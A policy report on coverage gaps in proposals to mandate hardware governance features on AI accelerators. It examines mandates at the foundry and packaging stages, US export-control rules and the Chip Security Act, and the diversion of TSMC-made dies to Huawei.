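# Coverage gaps when AI accelerators are made outside certified foundries and packagers

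## How an AI accelerator is made and where a mandate can attach

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most familiar kind, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. Huawei's Ascend chips now come from Chinese plants. Researchers have proposed that accelerators carry a governance feature, meaning circuitry or firmware that lets outsiders verify or limit how someone uses the chip. Several proposals would make the factories responsible for including it. A foundry (the plant that prints chips onto silicon) or a packaging house (the plant that joins chips and memory into one working part) would become certified by agreeing to build the feature in and let inspectors check. An accelerator is uncertified if it lacks the feature because one of the plants that made it is outside the mandate.

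The idea appeals because few firms make these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design and ASML in chipmaking equipment, and cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule could bind a handful of plants and leave the rest of the industry alone. But the concentration may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the dominance of a few firms will last about as long as engineers need to develop the more ambitious features. China also already makes accelerators in its own plants, and a mandate would bind those plants only if they accepted it.

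### From design file to data centre

Engineers at a design firm first describe an accelerator's circuit in code, using a hardware description language. Design software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors, and the firm sends the finished layout file to a foundry. Any governance circuit built into the silicon has to be in that file. Adding one later requires a new layout and new masks, the plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A leading-edge chip needs several dozen masks.

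At the foundry, lithography machines project the mask patterns onto a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Other machines etch and deposit material between exposures, and the whole process takes months. Foundries name each generation of their technology, called a process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer node. The finished wafer holds many copies of the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The logic die in Nvidia's H100 is very large, with 80 billion transistors on about 800 square millimetres, so only about sixty fit on a wafer. The foundry receives shapes to print and does not need to know what each block of circuitry does, which is a problem for any mandate that asks foundries to vouch for a feature. During testing, the manufacturer can burn a secret key into each die by blowing microscopic fuses. Location checks and licences generally rely on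 such a key.

A logic die is of little use for AI without memory fast enough to supply it with data. Memory makers stack thin memory dies to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging house mounts several stacks beside the logic die, usually on a slab of silicon that carries thousands of fine wires between them. A contract manufacturer solders the resulting package to a board with power regulators and network connections. A server maker then puts perhaps eight such boards in a chassis or seventy-two packages in a rack, and a data-centre operator supplies electricity, cooling and the network that lets thousands of accelerators work on one job.

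The table shows who controls each step and what a mandate could require there. The counts are rough and include only firms that can do the work at volume for data-centre accelerators.

| Step | Who controls it | Number of firms | What a mandate could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others | About twenty | Include the circuitry in the layout |
| Masks | The large foundries' own mask shops and a few independents | Under ten | Make masks only for approved layouts |
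| Logic die | TSMC, Samsung and Intel; SMIC in China, on older lithography machines | About four | Refuse layouts without the feature; load the keys |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT in China is trying to join them | Three | Sell HBM only to certified packaging houses |
| Package | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung; JCET and Tongfu in China | About ten | Refuse dies without the feature, or add a checking chip |
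| Board and server | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro, Inspur | Dozens | Mount only certified parts |
| Data centre | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and many smaller operators | Hundreds | Install or run only certified accelerators |

The logic die and the memory are made by the fewest companies, so a regulator would have to deal with only three or four at those steps. At the data centre stage it would have to watch hundreds of firms, though only a few dozen run anything very large. China has at least one firm working on every step. Its firms are far behind at some of them, but a Chinese accelerator can in principle go from layout to data centre without passing through a plant that any American or allied mandate would bind.

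### What a governance feature does

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer as long as the key has stayed in the chip. A usage report relies on counters. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic to neighbouring chips, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari summarises. If a chip could sign these totals in a way its owner could not forge, a developer could prove how much computation went into a training run. O'Gara and colleagues want such reports to keep the model and data private.

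A licence goes further and limits what the chip will do. The regulator issues a signed permit for a fixed amount of computation, a counter on the chip runs down, and at zero the chip stops until a new permit arrives. Software can perform location checks on existing chips, but Ansari rates tamper-resistant metering, which these permits depend on, as still needing research. He repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips carried it. On those figures, a programme that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Every accelerator sold before the feature was ready would lack it.

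### Coverage and the largest uncovered cluster

Coverage is the share of relevant computing power in accelerators that have the governance feature. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and what counts as "relevant" depends on the performance thresholds a regulator picks. The largest uncovered cluster, a separate measure, is the most powerful single system that one actor could build from accelerators without the feature. It depends on who holds the uncovered chips and whether they can wire them together.

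Coverage can stay the same while the size of the largest uncovered cluster varies widely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and 19 million carry the feature, so coverage is 95%. If 500 universities and small firms hold the other million, with 2,000 each and no way to pool them, the largest uncovered cluster is 2,000. If one government instead controls 600,000 of that million and can connect them, coverage is still 95%, but the largest uncovered cluster is 600,000. That is about six times the roughly 100,000 H100s that O'Gara and colleagues gave in 2025 as an example of what a frontier developer trains on.

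Coverage can also improve while the largest uncovered cluster grows. Suppose the world total doubles to 40 million the following year, while the uncovered stock grows only from 1 million to 1.2 million, of which that government now holds 800,000. Coverage rises to 97%, but the government's cluster has grown by a third. Coverage is probably the right measure for a domestic reporting scheme, which aims to see most of what companies are doing. The success of a treaty meant to rule out secret training runs at the frontier would depend on the size of the largest uncovered cluster.

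### Missing, smuggled and broken

A chip may lack the feature because the plant that made it never agreed to include it. This differs from smuggling, in which a chip with the feature reaches a buyer who is not allowed to own the chip, and from tampering, in which a lawful owner extracts the chip's key or rewrites its firmware.

Only a chip that never had the feature is a coverage gap. Smuggled chips, and chips whose feature someone has defeated, still count towards coverage, so even 100% coverage would not mean full control. Smuggling and tampering have their own remedies, which do nothing about a chip made without the feature. Smuggling gets most of the attention in Washington. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's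 chips had been diverted to China. Location checks are a sensible answer to that. The answer to tampering is stronger enclosures and inspection. Ansari thinks the realistic standard is hardware that shows evidence of interference, as nuclear inspectors expect of their seals, since no one can promise hardware that a state could never break.

### What is law in December 2026

No American rule in force in early December 2026 requires a foundry or packaging house to build a governance feature into an accelerator. The law mostly controls where chips go. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, and a separate rule calls for foundries to do due diligence on the customers and packaging houses behind advanced dies. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes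 a further Commerce rule, effective 19 November, that requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator can need a licence even for chips already on site. This is the closest rule in force to a deployment rule, which would govern the accelerators a data centre may install or run, but it applies according to who the customer is and requires no feature on the chip.

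Elsewhere the law relies on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Ansari notes that there is no independent technical check on the compute figures they report. The international schemes in his survey, including a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, are still proposals.

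The Chip Security Act is the closest American measure to a mandate, and it attaches to export. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered a version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered accelerator exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must let officials verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a barred destination. Periodic inventories at the customer's site, attestations from a trusted operator and location checks by software all qualify, so the mechanism need not be on the chip. The Congressional Budget Office interpreted the committee's version much the same way in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), and expected the work to require ten extra officials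 and cost $12 million through 2031.

The June text does not direct the Secretary to apply the requirement to firms that only fabricate chips, so TSMC would have no duty for a die that Nvidia designed. Nor does it direct the Secretary to order a kill switch, require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or regulate chips inside the United States. After further study, the Secretary could require enhanced mechanisms, but these too would apply at export or transfer, not at the factory.

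The text also provides for the coverage gap. The Secretary must assess every year how competitive foreign accelerators are. The Secretary may waive the requirements altogether after finding that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the Act. A large enough supply of uncertified chips could therefore lead the Secretary to lift the requirements from American ones.

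The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March to advance the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reposted by the office of Senator Banks, who sponsors a companion bill, cited unnamed sources who expected the bill to be in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version included it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the version that the House had passed lacked comparable provisions. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the negotiators needed agreed to put it in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves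 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bills had changed little, but negotiators had yet to release the final text, and Congress had yet to pass the package. The package is very likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it is unclear whether the fabrication exemption in the June text survived.

The chip industry's trade association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). That objection now looks weaker, at least for location tracking. In the week of the 3 December agreement, Eastland reports, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to adopt its software, which can track where processors are. It is unclear whether the software would withstand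 a customer determined to fool it. None of this applies to an Ascend accelerator that SMIC fabricates and a Chinese company installs in China, because no American exporter handles it.

### Five positions

Supporters of a mandate on the logic die want the feature in the silicon, where an owner can hardly remove it and only a few foundries need to comply. Others would apply the mandate to packaging houses, because every accelerator has to pass through one to get its memory, and a packaging house can refuse a die or add a checking chip beside it. Advocates of rules on boards, servers and data centres would control what operators may install and run, and worry less about where a chip came from. Those who favour diplomacy argue that no choice of stage will close the gap until every chipmaking country, including China, consents to the mandate and to checks on its plants. Critics of mandates, including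 a former congressman writing in Townhall, expect customers to turn to suppliers outside the rules, so stricter requirements on American chips would leave more of the world's computing power uncovered.

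## The case for a mandate on the logic die

The first argument for a mandate on the logic die is that a regulator would have to win over only a few foundries. TSMC alone made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

A foundry also prints every die in a production run from the same masks. If the governance feature is on those masks, every die includes it, and no packaging house or server maker can leave it off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) applies the same reasoning to theft. If the checking circuit is a separate part, a thief can divert accelerators before anyone fits it. That is much harder when the circuit and the computing logic share a mask. An attacker would also find it harder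 to alter signals that never leave the chip.

### Thousands of small licence checks

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the die. Each block controls a simple circuit that the chip cannot work without, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right. Each block works independently and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

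1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever grants permission.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the adder or switch stops working.

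An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the number changes every time. The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. The main version of the block also holds no secret, so a thief who reads out its public key can check licences but cannot write them.

Signature-checking blocks would add little to the die's transistor count. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This estimate excludes engineering time and the circuitry that carries numbers and licences around the die. Engineering time probably matters more, since CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip on a 5-nanometre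 process at more than $500 million.

Running the scheme would take some work too. If each block needs two licences a day, as Petrie assumes in one calculation, a cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Ordinary servers could produce them. However, a power cut would reset every allowance to zero, and the cluster would sit idle until new licences arrived.

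To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. The usual tool for editing a finished circuit is a focused ion beam, and most of these cannot resolve the features of chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. Petrie mainly considers a secret non-state project with a billion-dollar budget. A government that helps to design or make the chips would be much harder to stop, and is the adversary that matters most for a treaty. The design still exists only on paper, and Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness and no working prototypes.

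### A single checking processor

The alternative is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with a tamper-proof enclosure protecting both. The processor reads the instructions and data passing in and out and checks them against a set of rules. It can then sign a certificate stating, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. Its owner or a regulator can also configure it to stop the chip when a workload breaks a rule. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

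The guarantee processor can be a separate part, but a mandate would put it on the logic die. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small control processors, at least some of which have full access to the chip. Reprogramming one of these would be quicker than designing a new processor, but outsiders would have trouble confirming what the proprietary hardware was doing.

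A guarantee processor can check things that Petrie's blocks cannot, because a block checks only whether its licence is current. Ansari points out that a single processor is also a single point of failure, and that the published work does not address how much passing all the chip's traffic through one would slow the chip. The weakness of Petrie's blocks is that they are spread across the die, with no single enclosure around them.

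### Deep integration makes audits harder

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the more deeply designers build a feature into an accelerator, the harder it is for an owner to disable and for an outsider to inspect. Auditors of Petrie's blocks would have to confirm that every route for computation and data passes through several of them. They would need the layout of the whole chip, which a designer would consider one of its most valuable secrets, and they would have to repeat the check for each new design.

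Their suggested compromise is a self-contained block that the designer can publish in full. Auditors could then photograph the circuitry of a random sample of finished chips and compare it with the published design. This helps, but an auditor who trusts the block still has to know that data cannot bypass it. Petrie and Aarne address this with another design that puts the guarantee processor between the accelerator and the network, so that nobody has to trust the inside of the accelerator. The easiest place for the processor is the network card, but that is a separate part, so putting it there loses the advantage of the shared mask.

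How much this matters depends on who has to trust the chip. An American regulator could probably inspect an American company's layout in confidence. But China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's word for what is on the die, and the United States would be unlikely to accept Huawei's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification.

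### Why the feature would take years to arrive

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. To estimate how long the new chips would then take to displace the old ones, they use an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It suggests that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. The estimate by Aarne and colleagues that Ansari repeats is 5.5 to 8 years. Aarne co-wrote both estimates, so their agreement at the upper end is weak confirmation.

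One year for the design work looks optimistic. CSIS says major design and manufacturing changes take two to three years, and Petrie and Aarne mention sources that say large architectural changes take Nvidia three. Nvidia responded quickly to the October 2022 export controls with the A800 and H800, but these were modified versions of existing chips. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, new chips for the Chinese market would have taken several years to design.

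The displacement figure is the shakier part. It relies only on Nvidia chips and on data no later than April 2025, before most Blackwell chips had shipped. It also depends on how fast the world's stock of computing power grows. If every new chip carries the feature, nobody retires an old one, and the stock grows by a factor g each year, the old chips' share after t years is 1/g^t. With the stock doubling every year, old chips make up 15% of it after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9. If growth fell to 50% a year, reaching the same shares would take 4.6 and 6.7 years. Petrie and Aarne accept that slower growth would lengthen their estimate, and doubt that the current pace can continue past 2030, when AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

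| Assumptions | New designs | Displacing old chips | Total | Finished, if work starts at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's ranges | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Autumn 2030 to late 2034 |
| CSIS's design time | 2–3 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 4.7–6.9 years | Autumn 2031 to late 2033 |
| Growth slows from doubling to 50% a year | 1–4 years | 4.6–6.7 years | 5.6–10.7 years | Summer 2032 to autumn 2037 |

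Even the longest of these totals may be too short for a buyer who cannot get new chips. CSIS cites an early 2025 claim by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 Nvidia A100s, a chip launched in 2020. Old chips also keep running after they stop being competitive at the frontier, so a government could collect many of them while coverage elsewhere rose towards 100%. A die mandate does nothing about chips that already exist, though retrofitted parts might cover some of them and a census could at least locate them.

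### Dies and designs outside the mandate

The mandate also does not cover dies from foundries that have not joined. US export controls bar Chinese firms from using overseas plants for advanced AI chips, which forces that production into plants inside China, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. It also described Huawei building its own plants.

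Some customers of certified foundries will not have adopted the feature. Petrie and Aarne expect each type of accelerator to need its maker's help and probably years of preparation. A regulator could set a date after which foundries must turn away any design without the feature. That would close the gap but punish small firms whose chips are nearly ready. The alternative is a grace period, but every design made without the feature during that period would add to the stock of uncertified accelerators.

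A customer might also hide that its chip is an accelerator. This has already happened to TSMC on a very large scale.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, yet in 2023 and 2024 it obtained millions of Ascend logic dies from TSMC. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 6 August, John Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered the chips as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. He valued the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Sophgo denies involvement. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, it claimed to have no direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to clear its name.

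TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, exposed the scheme in October 2024 when it found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped the shipments and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. By then Huawei had most or all of the dies.

Estimates of the number of chips run from 2 million to 3 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei held all of them. heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, counted nearly 3 million chips matching the Sophgo design. Patel and colleagues give more than 2.9 million. The officials gave a minimum, so the higher estimates are compatible with theirs and probably closer to the true number.

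Huawei's intermediary paid about $170 each for 2.9 million dies. The Ascend 910C uses two, so the dies were enough for at most 1.45 million accelerators. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek researchers judged that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, so the upper limit is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Packaging losses and memory shortages would reduce that number. Even half that many in one cluster would be over four times the 100,000 H100s that O'Gara and colleagues gave as an example of a frontier training system.

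The consequences have been mild so far. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it American technology without a licence (South China Morning Post, *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, 2025). In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion on SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined", but Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026, 22 months after the discovery.

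### Would a die mandate have caught them?

The mandate would have failed if it had let customers declare whether their chips were AI accelerators. According to Moolenaar, Chinese companies and their fronts could at the time simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and end user. The foundry would have accepted Sophgo's order as something other than an accelerator and made the dies without a governance feature.

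A mandate that put the burden of proof on the customer would probably have caught the order. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to close this loophole, works that way for exports. A foundry has to presume that any chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip, unless one of several exceptions applies. Under a similar presumption, TSMC would have refused to make Sophgo's dies until it found the feature in the layout or had proof that the chip was not an accelerator. According to Epoch AI, the dies in the 910C measure about 665 square millimetres, far too big for a phone chip.

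TSMC would then have had to check the layout itself. Measuring the die and counting its transistors is easy. Finding the feature is manageable if the regulator supplies it as a finished block, since software can search the layout for the block's exact shapes and confirm that the public key is the right one. Establishing that the block controls anything is much harder, because Huawei's engineers could have included a perfect copy and routed the data around it. To catch that, TSMC would have had to reconstruct the circuit from its shapes and understand Huawei's design well enough to spot the bypass. It could instead have powered up sample dies without a licence to see whether they computed, but it would have needed test instructions from the customer it was checking.

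These checks are demanding, but they have one large advantage over vetting customers, which is that TSMC already has the layout, and the chip will not work unless the layout describes it accurately. TSMC warned in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips and how, as quoted in Bloomberg's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025), and front companies exploit that limit. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches made at TSMC through shell companies. If so, vetting was still failing months after the new rule.

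Petrie's blocks would have made the dies useless to Huawei unless the authoriser granted licences. A feature that only reported usage, by contrast, would have let Huawei run the chips and withhold the reports. Based on Petrie and Aarne's figures for design work, engineers would have had to start between 2019 and 2022 to have either feature in the dies that TSMC made in 2023.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by about June 2026. SMIC makes the replacements, so checks at TSMC cannot cover them.

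## The case for a mandate at the packaging stage

A logic die cannot train a model until a packaging house joins it to memory, whether SMIC made it or TSMC made it for a customer who lied. Packaging therefore gives regulators a second chance to catch a die they missed at the foundry. A certified packaging house could refuse any die it cannot trace to a certified foundry and add a checking chip to the ones it accepts.

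A packaging house can also see how many dies go into the finished part, which a foundry cannot. Suppose a customer orders a die with 20 billion transistors, which could pass for a phone processor, and has a packaging house join four of them to memory. The finished part has 80 billion transistors, as many as an H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raises much the same concern in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), that a customer could order a die just below the transistor count that would raise suspicion, then hire a packager to build it into something over the legal limit.

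Packaging is also a good stage at which to count accelerators. Every die a packager receives should end up in a finished part, in scrap or in inventory, so inspectors who know how many dies the foundry shipped can check the packager's totals against that number. They would have to verify reported scrap strictly. If a packager receives a million dies for a two-die accelerator and reports 10% of them as broken when the true figure is 5%, it can keep 50,000 working dies, enough for 25,000 unrecorded accelerators.

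### A checking chip inside the package

A machine on the packaging line would place a small security chip on the interposer, the piece of silicon that carries the logic die and the memory. During testing, the security chip and the logic die would exchange keys and store them in fuses, so neither would later work with a replacement for the other. The packager would then enter the accelerator's serial number in a registry. Once the accelerator was in use, the security chip could respond to location checks, sign usage reports or count down the remaining use allowed under a licence.

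An owner can ignore a security chip unless it controls something the accelerator needs. The best candidate is probably the connection to other accelerators. AMD's MI300 accelerators already put their external connections on separate dies, underneath the ones that do the computing. A security processor built into such a die would have access to all the traffic leaving the package, and an accelerator without that die could not join a cluster. Petrie and Aarne also favour placing their guarantee processor between the accelerator and the network, but on a network card instead of inside the package.

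A mandate at the packaging stage is attractive mainly because the security chip can be simple and public. It does not need a leading-edge process, one design could serve many accelerators, and its designer could publish the whole layout. Nvidia would not have to show a foreign inspector the layout of its logic die. Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. On a $30,000 accelerator, 5% is $1,500, and a small chip made on an old process should cost far less. Manufacturing losses are more of a worry, since one bad joint on the security chip could ruin a package full of expensive memory.

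A packaging house could also seal the parts in a tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think a chip-level enclosure may be more secure because it leaves an attacker less surface to work on, though a larger one might still be needed to keep tools away from the chip. Any enclosure has to let out the accelerator's heat, about 700 watts for an H100.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to add the security chip every time. A foundry would need new masks to leave a circuit off the logic die, but a packaging house could leave out the security chip for a single night shift just by reprogramming the machine that places the parts.

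The obvious remedy is a lock that keeps the logic die from starting until it receives a signal from its own security chip. Without the lock, the security chip protects against dishonest owners but not against dishonest packagers. But the lock has to be on the logic die, so a packaging mandate that works even if the packager is dishonest is partly a die mandate. The lock would be much smaller than Petrie's ten thousand blocks, but auditors would still have to confirm that nothing on the die bypasses it, which is the check designers would least like to allow.

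### The foundry due-diligence rule

No American rule requires a packaging house to install a security chip. The nearest working model is the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which makes some packaging houses vouch for what they package. In BIS's January 2025 text, the presumption that a die from a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip applies to packaging houses as well as foundries. The restriction starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, where TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The threshold is lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

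An exporter can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS trusts. Otherwise, someone who handles the finished package has to count its transistors. This can be the foundry, if it does its own packaging outside China and other embargoed countries, or a packaging house on BIS's approved list. A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors escapes the presumption. If it has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028.)

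The packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the most transistors its process can fit on a square millimetre, then adding the results for all dies in the package made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors on a square millimetre, so one of Huawei's 665-square-millimetre Ascend dies would come to about 60 billion, twice the limit. If this method overstates the count, the packager can run design software on the layout file to get a more accurate one.

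BIS chose to count transistors because it found performance too hard to check. Contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and even with the file, working out how fast the chip will be can be difficult. A foundry that had to certify a governance circuit on the logic die would face the same difficulty. Certifying a separate chip would be easier for a packaging house, because an X-ray of the finished package would show whether the chip was there, though not whether it worked.

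The January 2025 lists name 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon, and 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor. New applicants must keep records and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. BIS chose the first 24 packagers by reviewing public and government information about each, which is much less thorough than inspecting their production lines.

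No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can join either list, because BIS believes such a company could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. This is a sensible precaution for an export control, but a mandate that copied it would exclude Chinese packagers even if they offered to let inspectors in.

The approval also applies to a company, not to a particular plant. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, whose authors include a former TSMC lawyer, advised even approved companies to consider moving packaging out of China. It cited reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders to Chinese plants for packaging, including plants owned by approved companies, which was apparently stricter than the rule required.

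The rule also produces only a partial count of restricted chips. Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the restricted chips they make for "authorised" designers, including product names and quantities. Authorised status is provisional and applies to companies from Taiwan and friendly countries that are not yet on the approved list. The reports do not cover approved designers, so they omit Nvidia's chips, the largest part of the market. A mandate meant to measure coverage would have to extend the reports to all designers.

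### Changes since January 2025

The rule's legal status was uncertain for more than a year. Its presumption depended on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) considered the due-diligence rule still in effect. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm this publicly, because a foundry that read the announcement differently might start sending bare dies to unapproved designers again. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries had followed the rule. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion that resulted from ignoring the rule.

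Designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply to BIS for approval. After that date, only applicants could count as authorised, and only for 180 days. BIS moved the date to 31 December in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) and estimated that the delay would add 20 approved designers.

The largest change took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and reduced the number of ways to rebut the presumption. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), designers from China and some other countries can no longer rebut it unless they are approved or authorised. Chinese designers cannot be either, so a packaging house's transistor count no longer helps them, however small the chip, and their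 foundries need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot become authorised either, and expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

In effect, BIS has stopped relying on packagers' statements about Chinese designs and again considers who designed the chip. Its stated aim is to oversee companies that use advanced plants in third countries, so the change is not evidence that approved packagers had been lying. But it means the closest thing to a packaging-stage check now applies mainly to customers that concern Washington less.

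The rule has also burdened makers of ordinary chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused several shipments to designers inside and outside China while it reviewed compliance. A source told Nikkei that the rule affected phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. TSMC had not confirmed the pause when The Vanguard USA wrote about it. A packaging mandate that presumed every modern die to be an accelerator would probably cause the same delays, unless it set a higher limit or applied only to packages with high-bandwidth memory.

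### Who can package an accelerator

TSMC packages most of the world's leading accelerators on its own lines, using a process called CoWoS, and Nvidia is the largest customer. Samsung and Intel have comparable processes. ASE and Amkor, the two largest contract packagers, take some of the work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. The table gives rough shares of the 2024 revenue of the ten largest contract packagers, a group that excludes TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

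| Company | Home | Share of top-ten revenue | Some plants abroad | Approved by BIS in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | Taiwan | 45% | Malaysia, South Korea | Yes |
| Amkor | United States | 15% | South Korea, Vietnam | Yes |
| JCET | China | 12% | South Korea, Singapore | No |
| Tongfu | China | 8% | Malaysia | No |
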